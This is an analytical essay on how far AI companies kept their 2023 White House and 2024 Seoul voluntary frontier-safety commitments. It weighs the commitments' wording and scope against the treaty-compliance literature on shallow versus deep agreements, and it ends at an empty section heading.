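# Compliance with voluntary frontier AI safety commitments, and whether those commitments were deep enough for compliance to matter

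## What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI systems made two sets of voluntary safety promises to governments. If they have kept most of those promises, that may show that competitors can agree to hold back and keep to the agreement. It may also show only that they chose promises that were easy to keep. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained many good compliance records among states this way.

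The White House commitments are a list of eight promises that the Biden administration announced in July 2023; 16 companies had signed it by July 2024. The governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and 20 companies have signed those. Ten companies signed both, so the two lists together cover 26. (A later White House pledge, the Joint Commitment of September 2026, is a separate document.)

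Both sets of commitments mainly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in mid-2023. A model is a very large collection of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is why both texts mention theft.

### The White House list

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. What they signed, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), comes to this:

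1. They will red-team new models, that is, test them by deliberately trying to make them do harm or fail, using both their own staff and independent experts. They will do so for all major public releases. The risks to look at include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias.
2. They will "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
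3. They will invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders. Only staff whose jobs require it will have access, a programme will look for insider threats, and the weights will stay in a secure environment.
4. They will give outsiders a reason to report flaws, through prizes, contests or the bug bounty programmes (payments for finding faults) that many of them already ran for other software.
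5. They will develop watermarks or records of origin so that users can tell when audio or images come from an AI, and tools to check whether a given piece of content came from their system. Text falls outside this item, and so do the default voices of AI assistants. The duty covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed the watermark.
6. They will publish a report for every significant new public release, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.
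7. They will prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and they "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children.
8. They will develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and support education and training for students and workers.

A scope clause above the list considerably narrows the July commitments. Where an item mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning more powerful than models such as GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2, which the clause names. For those items, the clause exempted every model already on the market and any later model from a trailing company that remained less powerful than the leading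 models.

That exemption would have applied to much of the next round of signatories. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Several sell chips, design software or data services, and few seemed likely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4. Presumably for that reason, the text for the new signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

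If a company whose best model is well below GPT-4 releases a somewhat better one, the September wording requires red-teaming and a report, while the July wording requires neither. For OpenAI, then at the front, the two wordings are nearly equivalent. Neither covers a smaller, cheaper version of a company's flagship model, however many people use it. Neither attaches a date to "current". If the word means the summer of 2023, almost every serious model since then is in scope, but if it means the day of release, only models that set a new record are. The examples named in the July text favour the first reading but do not settle the question. The September document also does not state whether the seven July signatories moved to the new scope.

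Other edits in September loosened the duties instead. The companies would now red-team and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and would attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The relevance condition is sensible, since a photo-retouching tool has little need for a radiological weapons test. The exception for contracts is more problematic, because companies write their own contracts and could use them to limit their duties.

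Apple was the last company to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments, on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

In both versions of the commitments, the companies "intend" them to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration described the commitments as a bridge to government action, so it evidently expected the regulations fairly soon. No federal statute of that breadth followed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) points out that although the government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, nobody rescinded the commitments. State law makes the clause harder to apply. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier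 AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes at length, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a policy on catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the law replaces any of the commitments, which range from watermarking to cancer research, because they do not specify who decides.

The White House pledges are not legally binding, as Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) noted when the second group of companies signed. Fortune (2023) had observed in July that some items call for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

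### The Seoul text

The Seoul commitments date from 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit. The UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA (2024), an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps a full copy. Nine of the 16 original signatories had also signed the White House list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai in China. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI are on the White House list but did not sign the Seoul commitments.

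Its central promise, made in the opening paragraph, is that each company will publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. This is the only deadline in either document. The UK government added four more companies to the list on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, according to MLex (2025). They were Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

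A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and how it responds to any it finds. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. The first company policy of this kind appeared that September, about eight months before the companies met in Seoul. Most frameworks are built around thresholds, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes as levels of dangerous capability, set in advance, that trigger heightened protections or restrictions once a model crosses them.

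A threshold has two parts, a description of what the model can do and a consequence for the company, and a framework can be vague about either. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, which METR excerpts, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices, people with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards are required even during development.

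The Seoul text groups its eight commitments under three outcomes, and the first five concern managing risk. The companies will assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and monitor how close their models come to them (II). They will explain how they choose and apply safeguards to stay within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights (III). They will set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue developing or deploying it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold (IV). They will keep investing in their ability to do all this (V).

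Commitment IV also contains the most demanding sentence in either document. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds. The 2023 White House list has no similar commitment, so a company could red-team a model, find alarming results, publish them and still release the model without breaking any item on the list.

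Under the second outcome, accountability, the companies promised to adhere to commitments I–V and to assign people and sufficient resources to the work (VI). Under the third, transparency, they promised to tell the public how they are implementing the first six commitments (VII) and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models and frameworks (VIII).

The opening paragraph also states that, because the science is young, the signatories' approaches to meeting these outcomes "may evolve", and that they will give their reasons for any changes in public updates. The text therefore allows a company to change its framework if it explains why.

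The Seoul document also adopts the White House list. Its signatories "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", and eight practices follow in the same order as in 2023, often in the same words. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) says explicitly that the new commitments build on the American ones. But roughly only the headings carried over. In 2023 the item on model weights included a paragraph on restricted access and insider-threat detection, and the item on public reports listed what they should contain. The Seoul list omits both, drops the words "watermarking" and "provenance", and asks for red-teaming only against "severe and novel threats". For companies that signed only the Seoul text, such as Mistral AI and xAI, the eight commitments are therefore considerably narrower and less detailed than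 for Google or OpenAI, which signed both.

### Where the wording binds

The White House list uses its firmest language for actions a company can take once, or once per release, such as publishing a report, setting up a bounty or limiting access to the weights. Elsewhere the verbs describe effort. A company can "work toward" information sharing, "prioritize" research and "support" education for years without reaching a point at which it has failed. The text of item two requires much less than its heading suggests. The companies commit to establish or join a forum that "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, so a company that joins and shares nothing has arguably complied.

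The words "They will" introduce all eight Seoul commitments, which is a stronger start, but much of the detail uses "should". Thresholds should have input from trusted actors, align with relevant international agreements, and come with an explanation and specific examples. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. It qualifies whether a company assesses risk before and during training, considers evaluation results, gives its home government a say in the thresholds, and shares confidential detail with that government.

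Both texts leave important terms undefined. The White House list does not define "overall more powerful", "major public releases" or "robust". Wang and colleagues found the wording vague so often that they had to break the eight items into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own before they could score any company. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this means that a signatory whose models trail the leaders has to publish a framework but has few or no models to apply it to. The Seoul text does not define "severe", "intolerable", "adequately mitigated" or "trusted actors". It also does not specify which dangers a framework has to cover, whereas the White House list at least names biology, hacking and self-replication.

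The promise not to deploy depends on the meaning of "intolerable." The law firm Freshfields reads the clause as covering risks that each company itself deems intolerable, and the text supports that reading. The company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk below the threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the clause "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. It could be, but its strength depends entirely on where the company sets the threshold, which it may later change. A company that sets a very high threshold has promised little.

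Governments had some intention of narrowing this freedom. On the summit's second day, 27 of them and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds (Computer Weekly, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*). By January 2026, no single authoritative and universally accepted set existed, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) described the companies' own thresholds as ad hoc, thinly justified and hard for outsiders to check, since they often rest on internal tests. It compared three companies' policies on hacking. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm would result. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for hacking.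 The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but stay under Google DeepMind's, and the Seoul wording permits this.

The White House list is in some ways stricter on reporting than the later Seoul text. Item six calls for a document with named contents at every significant release, and the main exception is for findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. Anyone can check on release day whether the document has been published. But the list includes no duty to report on the commitments themselves, so a company need never tell the public whether it has an insider-threat programme, for example. Commitment VII of the Seoul text fills that gap in principle by calling for public transparency on implementation. However, it exempts anything that would increase risk, or that would divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to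 the societal benefit", and it leaves that weighing to the company. Commitment VIII calls for each company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and its adherence to its framework, so a company can meet it by saying that they take no part.

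## Why high compliance may only show that a commitment was shallow

In the 1990s, lawyers and political scientists argued over how much a good record of compliance with treaties proves. The treaties covered tariffs, missiles, fishing and pollution, but the dispute is relevant to any promise that no court or police force enforces.

### The managerial school

The more hopeful position is that of scholars whose critics named them the managerial school. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, were among its leading figures. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that states tend to comply with their treaties and that few breaches are deliberate.

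Chayes and Chayes admitted that the evidence for a general tendency to comply was weak. International lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", but Chayes and Chayes knew of no data behind it and doubted that anyone could collect any. It is unclear, for example, how a tally should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treated the tendency to comply as a working assumption, with the same status as the rival assumption that states break treaties whenever doing so serves their interests, and gave reasons for finding their own assumption plausible.

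One reason is that ministries do not have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so officials follow the rule by default, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues. Officials also feel bound by what their governments have signed, and expect others to. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in force, the United States would have made some limited response. The same system in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) treaty would, they argued, have provoked hostility across the whole relationship. Finally, states write treaties to suit their interests, consulting many departments, often for years, so they usually sign terms they can accept.

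That last reason already contains much of the objection that critics raised three years later. Chayes and Chayes themselves wrote that when compliance looks doubtful, negotiators may settle for "a looser, more general engagement". They were optimistic about this, since a loose agreement may be the start of more serious attention to the problem.

On breaches they had somewhat firmer ground. They cited a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane of two hundred years of American foreign relations, in which he identified only forty "theoretically interesting" cases where an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. They suggested three common causes of apparent breaches, which they likened to defences in court:

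- **Ambiguity.** The ABM treaty required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably allowed. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this contributed to the decision to build another radar, at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.
- **Limited capacity.** A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers. That takes a law, a competent regulator and money.
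- **Time.** Regulatory treaties aim at social and economic changes that do not happen on signature. Critics paraphrased this cause more broadly, as social or economic change that governments cannot control.

If these are the usual causes, punishment makes little sense. The school instead recommends better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency, which deters cheating because a government that expects to be found out expects to gain less from it. Its members saw sanctions as burdensome, available mainly to great powers, and liable to start a feud. Chayes and Chayes judged a treaty by whether overall compliance stayed "acceptable" given the interests it was meant to protect, even if some violations occurred.

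### The orchestra that plays easy pieces

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of these facts, including that compliance was generally good and that states rarely punished breaches. But they rejected the inference that penalties therefore matter little, and used a story about school music to explain why.

A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in another district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes. She cannot tell from this whether rehearsal matters unless she accounts for the difficulty of the pieces, because an orchestra that seldom rehearses can avoid mistakes by playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky.

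Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to keep breaking. The treaties that exist are therefore a sample that the parties chose from many possible agreements, partly because these were easy to keep. Because of this selection problem, high compliance could mean that states would keep almost any treaty without the threat of penalties, but it could equally mean that they sign only the treaties that need no penalties.

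The disagreement between the managerial school and its critics matters most when a government wants a much more demanding treaty. Suppose it takes the good compliance record as proof that penalties are unnecessary, and negotiates the new treaty without them. The parties will comply about as well as before if the managerial school is right, but if its critics are right, compliance will be worse in a way that nobody could have predicted from the earlier record.

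Downs and colleagues called their measure of how hard a treaty is to keep its "depth". Ideally, depth would be the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures. Since nobody can say what the perfect treaty would be, they proposed measuring how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They counted what the text requires rather than what states go on to do, because others judge compliance against the text. They admitted that this more practical definition can mislead, because where states have little to gain from cooperating, even a treaty that secures all of the possible gains will look shallow.

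The definition depends on a counterfactual, and they suggested two ways to estimate it. One assumes the status quo at signing would have continued, and the other extends the earlier year-to-year trend. They called both crude, and the choice between them can greatly change the estimated depth. Imagine a country that emits 100 units of a pollutant and signs a treaty to emit no more than 90 in five years. Measured against the status quo, the treaty has a depth of 10. If emissions were already falling by 3 units a year, they would have reached 85 anyway, so the treaty required no further cuts. If they were rising by 3 units a year, they would have reached 115, so the depth is 25.

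### Why deeper agreements need heavier penalties

Some agreements need no penalties, however much they change what states do. Once everyone has settled on a radio frequency or an air traffic rule, a state that departs from it mostly hurts itself. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Tariffs are different, at least in the model that Downs and colleagues used. Two states both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by keeping its own tariff high while the other's is low. This is a mixed-motive game, and its best-known form is the prisoners' dilemma. If the two states met only once, both would cheat.

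They meet repeatedly, however, so a state that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. Whether that deters it depends on how much it gains by cheating and how much it then loses. Let *d* be the depth of the agreement, G(d) the one-off gain from cheating, and B(d) the benefit of cooperation that the cheat loses in each of the *n* periods for which the other side retaliates. People value a future benefit less than a present one, so each period's loss is multiplied by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every period of waiting. Cheating does not pay when

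G(d) ≤ B(d)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

Downs and colleagues put the condition in words: the punishment must hurt the cheat at least as much as the violation could benefit it.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why depth matters. Let B = 10d and G = 5d², so that doubling the depth doubles the benefit of cooperating but quadruples the temptation to cheat. Set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5% per period. Dividing both sides of the condition by 5d leaves d ≤ 2(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ), which gives these limits:

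| Periods of punishment | Sum of the discount factors | Deepest agreement that holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.62 | 15.2 |
| Endless | 19 | 38 |

At a depth of 1, a cheat gains 5 and loses 9.5 in a single period of retaliation, so a very mild threat is enough to deter cheating. At a depth of 10, a cheat gains 500, and the other side has to threaten at least six periods of retaliation. At a depth of 40, a cheat gains 8,000 and loses only 7,600 even if retaliation never ends, so no threat of this kind works, although both sides would be better off if both complied. If the two sides are less patient, with δ at 0.8, even endless retaliation supports a depth of only 8.

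In the paper's example, both states would set tariffs of 100% if they did not cooperate. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each side threatens two periods of retaliation, but even endless retaliation cannot support a cut larger than 37.19%. These figures come from assumed payoffs and a δ of 0.95, so they are not estimates for any real trade agreement. More generally, as a treaty deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so deeper treaties need longer punishments.

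If both sides believe the threat of punishment and can see what the other does, neither cheats and neither has to punish. An outsider would then see full compliance and no sanctions whether the agreement was shallow and hardly needed the threat, or deeper and would have collapsed without it. Few visible sanctions are therefore poor evidence that penalties do not matter.

The model does not specify who punishes cheating. Downs and colleagues mentioned formal bodies, domestic courts, retaliation by a single state, and pressure on an unrelated issue, and suspected that informal, uncoordinated penalties often work best. Loss of reputation could also deter cheating if the damage were large enough. The penalty need not match the offence. An equal tariff in return may seem fair, but it will not deter a state that loses less from the tariff than it gains by cheating.

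### The historical cases

The argument fails if few important agreements are mixed-motive games. Downs and colleagues admitted that this is hard to settle because nobody can observe governments' payoffs directly, so they looked for two things that should follow if they were right. First, deep agreements without enforcement should be rare. Second, when states break treaties, self-interest should often be the reason. Broken treaties are a less biased sample than treaties in general, because even if states sign few agreements that tempt them to cheat, those few should account for a large share of the breaches.

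American arms control since 1945 fits the claim about rarity fairly well. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States had none under construction. It allowed the Soviet Union to finish those it was building and both sides to add submarine missiles. The SALT II treaty cut launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues quoted the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who noted a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and what both sides already planned to build.

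The treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The START treaty reduced the strategic missiles and bombers it covered by about 30% and warheads by 40%, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe. Neither provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubted that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the cuts are measured against the conduct of a Soviet state that no longer exists. They compared this to judging the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War. Their objection is reasonable, but it is weaker for the INF treaty, which was signed in December 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

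Trade offers a better test because its rules became stricter over decades among largely the same parties. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that lost a dispute could veto both the ruling and any retaliation, and the members authorised sanctions only once. The Uruguay Round of negotiations then lowered trade barriers much further and created the World Trade Organization (WTO), under which rulings and retaliation go ahead unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believed that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger penalties. The timing is consistent with this view, but the cuts and penalties were agreed together, so the case cannot show how deep the cuts would have been without the WTO's new powers.

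Their main example of a breached agreement was the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they considered the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. It limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Ambiguity explains some of these problems, since the treaty did not define "fortification", but it hardly explains warships heavier than their owners admitted. Lack of capacity explains even less, because these states were building more than they had promised.

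Self-interest was also prominent in trade. Governments knew that subsidies for wheat flour and pasta would go against their partners' expectations, but granted them because farmers and manufacturers wanted protection. The United States threatened or imposed retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT between 1974 and 1994. Similarly, rich countries in fisheries agreements could have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw little reason to make their fishermen obey rules that other countries' fishermen would ignore.

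The most instructive case is oil pollution from tankers, which the managerial school cited in support of its own view. From 1954 to 1978, states tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 they instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. The managerial school credited transparency, because an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could also detain or turn away a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and that one day's detention cost its operator some $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Both explanations seem right, since ports had to be able to identify violators to penalize them, and being identified would have cost an owner nothing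 if there were no penalty.

Downs and colleagues offered these examples as counterexamples to the view that enforcement is unimportant, and a few good ones are enough for that. They did not claim that the examples were typical. The examples are not a random sample, so they do not show how often deep agreements fail without penalties.

Downs and colleagues also made two concessions that summaries of their article tend to omit. They accepted that some deep agreements clearly exist without much enforcement. They also accepted that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined, because such changes can remove the temptation to cheat. If a clean technology becomes cheaper than a dirty one, for example, a strict limit on pollution needs no penalty. They did not think this helped policymakers much, since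 nobody knows how to bring about such changes on demand. The changes can also make cooperation harder. Downs and colleagues thought the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons were weakening partly because the weapons had become relatively cheaper.

### Can the argument be wrong?

The most serious problem is circularity. If someone calls every kept promise shallow because it was kept, no record of compliance can count against the theory. Downs and colleagues avoided this in principle by defining depth separately from compliance. But they were quicker to look for a different baseline when a deep treaty appeared to succeed than when a shallow one did, and a determined sceptic could do the same with any case.

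"Enforcement" can be defined too loosely in a similar way. Neither SALT nor START had formal penalties, yet Dai, another scholar of compliance, read the 1996 article as showing that fear of retaliation helped the United States and the Soviet Union keep some of their arms agreements. That is plausible for two nuclear powers. But if an unspoken threat counts as enforcement, a defender of the theory can find one behind almost any deep agreement that the parties kept. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to define "depth" and "penalty" before checking whether the parties complied.

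The status quo baseline is also weak because parties may change their behaviour in anticipation of an agreement. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. Downs and colleagues took this as a sign of shallowness, but it could also mean that companies and governments adjusted early because they expected the rules. If a commitment had its full effect before signing, it would look as though it required nothing when compared with behaviour on the day of signing.

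Compliance is hard to measure. Simmons (1998) pointed out in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of the field, that a compliance rate needs a denominator and that it is far from clear what to count. Compliance with the rulings of international courts is easier to measure, but governments that submit to a court are probably those already willing to make concessions, so selection distorts these data too.

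Compliance does not show that an agreement did any good. Scholars distinguish compliance from effectiveness, as in the title of Raustiala (2000), *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the whaling convention, whose members fully respected their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. A country can also break a commitment and still achieve more than one that complies. If it promises to cut pollution by 40% and manages 20%, it has reduced pollution more than a country that promised 5% and delivered it.

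Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, challenged the explanation for shallowness. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one. Fearon modelled this in two stages. Each side first holds out for the deal it prefers, and once they settle, they play a repeated prisoners' dilemma. States that care more about the future are less tempted to cheat in the second stage, but more tempted to hold out in the first, because they give more weight to the lasting benefits of a better deal. In one of his examples, where both sides discount the future by 10% a year, they settle within a year about 63% of the time. By his formula, the average wait is one year, and it doubles if they discount by 5%.

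An agreement may therefore be shallow or missing because the parties could not agree on terms, not because they feared cheating. Fearon proposed a way to tell the difference. If fear of cheating keeps leaders from a deal that would make them all much better off, they should be unhappy about it and looking for ways to monitor and enforce one. Downs and colleagues had not shown that American and Soviet leaders felt this way. When Fearon looked at the 1950s, he found some evidence that poor monitoring had prevented deeper agreements, but more evidence that the United States preferred to hold out. In a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting enough in return.

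Stronger penalties would have done little about that. Still, Fearon agreed with Downs and colleagues about selection. He expected that when states think an agreement would be impossible to monitor or enforce, they will not bargain, will discuss how to make monitoring possible, or will "commit" to something vague for political purposes.

### Screening and constraining

Later scholars restated the selection problem as a question they could test with data: do treaties screen their members or constrain them? A treaty screens if it attracts states that would have behaved well anyway, and it constrains if joining changes what a state does.

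The best-known exchange concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as trade. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments already differed from the rest in ways that made them more likely both to accept the article and to follow it. When she modelled the decision to accept together with later behaviour, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had accepted with others that had looked similar beforehand but had not, and still found that acceptance constrained what governments did.

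The disagreement is partly about method. Matching similar countries removes only the differences a researcher can observe, so it cannot account for a government's private intention to liberalise. Von Stein's approach is designed to allow for hidden differences but depends on assumptions about how they work. Both sides accepted, however, that comparing members with non-members is not enough. A better study also examines what members did before they joined and whether their behaviour changed when they did.

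Screening has some value of its own, since a promise that only reliable parties will make helps others identify them. A promise may also constrain a government without outside penalties, by helping people inside it who already wanted to comply. Duck of Minerva's *international institutions mobilize* (2013), a post on a political science blog, suggested that this happens only within a narrow range, when supporters of compliance are strong enough to win with the institution's help but too weak to win without it.

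### What the AI record can test

The two schools expect different things from the AI companies' promises, and most of the differences are visible from outside:

| What to look at | If the managerial school is right | If the enforcement school is right |
|---|---|---|
| Promises that companies kept | Costly promises fare about as well as cheap ones, once wording and capacity are allowed for | Most required little that companies were not already doing |
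| Promises that companies broke | The wording was vague, or the company lacked staff, money or time | The promise was clear and costly, and the company was able to keep it |
| Growing competition | Companies ask for clarification, help or more time | Companies break costly promises or weaken them |
| More transparency without penalties | Compliance improves generally | Compliance improves mainly where it is cheap |

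Differences between companies should also help show whether capacity or temptation is the main problem. If it is capacity, small and new signatories should have the worst records, and the richest laboratories the best. If it is temptation, the leaders may do badly on the very promises that would slow them down. Fearon's argument adds a test based on what executives say and do. If fear of being undercut keeps them from promising more, they should be asking for verification and binding rules. If they are holding out for better terms, they should be arguing over whose models a rule would cover and where to set its thresholds.

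Vague wording makes some of these tests less reliable than they look. The managerial school treats ambiguity as an innocent cause of breaches, but companies can also choose vague wording to avoid ever being in breach. Chayes and Chayes knew that negotiators sometimes choose wording that each party can interpret as it wants. When a company misses a vague commitment, we can't tell from the text alone whether the company misunderstood it or wanted it vague.

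The clearest evidence against the 1996 argument would be a company that kept a promise even though doing so significantly hurt it, its rivals did not hold back, and nobody could punish it for breaking it. The Seoul commitment not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own threshold could produce such a case. For example, a company might finish a model, find that its safeguards fall short, and withhold it while a competitor releases a similar one. Even then, someone would have to show that the company would have released the model without the promise, and was not just avoiding lawsuits or waiting for a better product.

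## Whether a theory about states applies to companies

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wrote about governments, but some of their reasoning applies to anyone who makes a promise. *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law, Good Governance*, by the environmental lawyers Zaelke and Higdon, explains compliance by states and by firms in the same way. Both weigh what they would gain and lose by breaking a rule, and both also follow norms, or fail to because they lack the means. The 1996 argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also assumes that the parties choose their own terms, that each gains by cheating, that the others can retaliate, and that everyone will be around long enough for retaliation to matter.

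### Do AI companies fit the assumptions?

AI companies have at least as much choice over their terms as states do. States usually settle a treaty's limits before they sign it, but under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its safety framework and sets its thresholds after signing. A company can therefore choose easy terms both by signing a loose text and by later deciding what the text means. Companies that signed late had less say in the wording, but they could still decline to sign.

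A company's incentive to break a commitment depends on what it promised. A company that cuts two weeks of testing can release its model two weeks sooner, and one that withholds a finished model gives up sales that a rival may take. The tariff model fits these cases fairly well. It fits the protection of model weights less well, because a company that leaves its weights unprotected risks losing its main asset. The company would do much of this security work without a pledge, though it may still spend too little because it does not bear all the harm that a stolen model could do. Companies have little reason to break a promise to offer training courses for students, because the courses cost little and bring good publicity.

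Even for the costly promises, the tariff model may be wrong about what executives want. Suppose the heads of two laboratories both believe that an unsafe model could be a disaster for them too. Each might prefer to test thoroughly as long as the other does, and cut corners only for fear that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In such a game, reliable inspection would be enough, because neither side wants to cheat a rival that is complying, and the managerial school would be right to emphasise transparency over penalties. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies are in this situation, because executives who intend to race also have good reason to say they would slow down if everyone else did.

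The assumption about retaliation fits companies badly. A government can respond to a partner's cheating on tariffs by raising its own, but a laboratory that skips safety tests because a rival did also hurts the companies that kept their promises and makes an accident more likely. The laboratory may not find out about the breach, since most testing happens in private. Rivals would also struggle to agree on formal penalties. King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry, that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties companies can impose on each other for breaking a collective agreement.

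The AI companies made their promises to governments and the public, not to each other. If one party seriously breaches a treaty, the others can usually suspend their own obligations. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text releases a company from its commitments because a rival has broken its own.

Companies are also less permanent than states. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, two months before Inflection appeared among the Seoul signatories. Neither set of commitments provides for a signatory's sale, break-up or exit from the market.

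In the repeated game, a risk of exit has the same effect as impatience. In the previous section's invented example, endless retaliation with a discount factor of 0.95 supported an agreement with a depth of up to 38. Suppose there is also a 10% chance in each period that the relationship ends because a company is bought or gives up. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The sum of the discount factors falls from 19 to about 5.9, and the maximum depth falls to about 11.8. A company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has a similar reason to ignore retaliation.

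### Racing rivals and bargaining with governments

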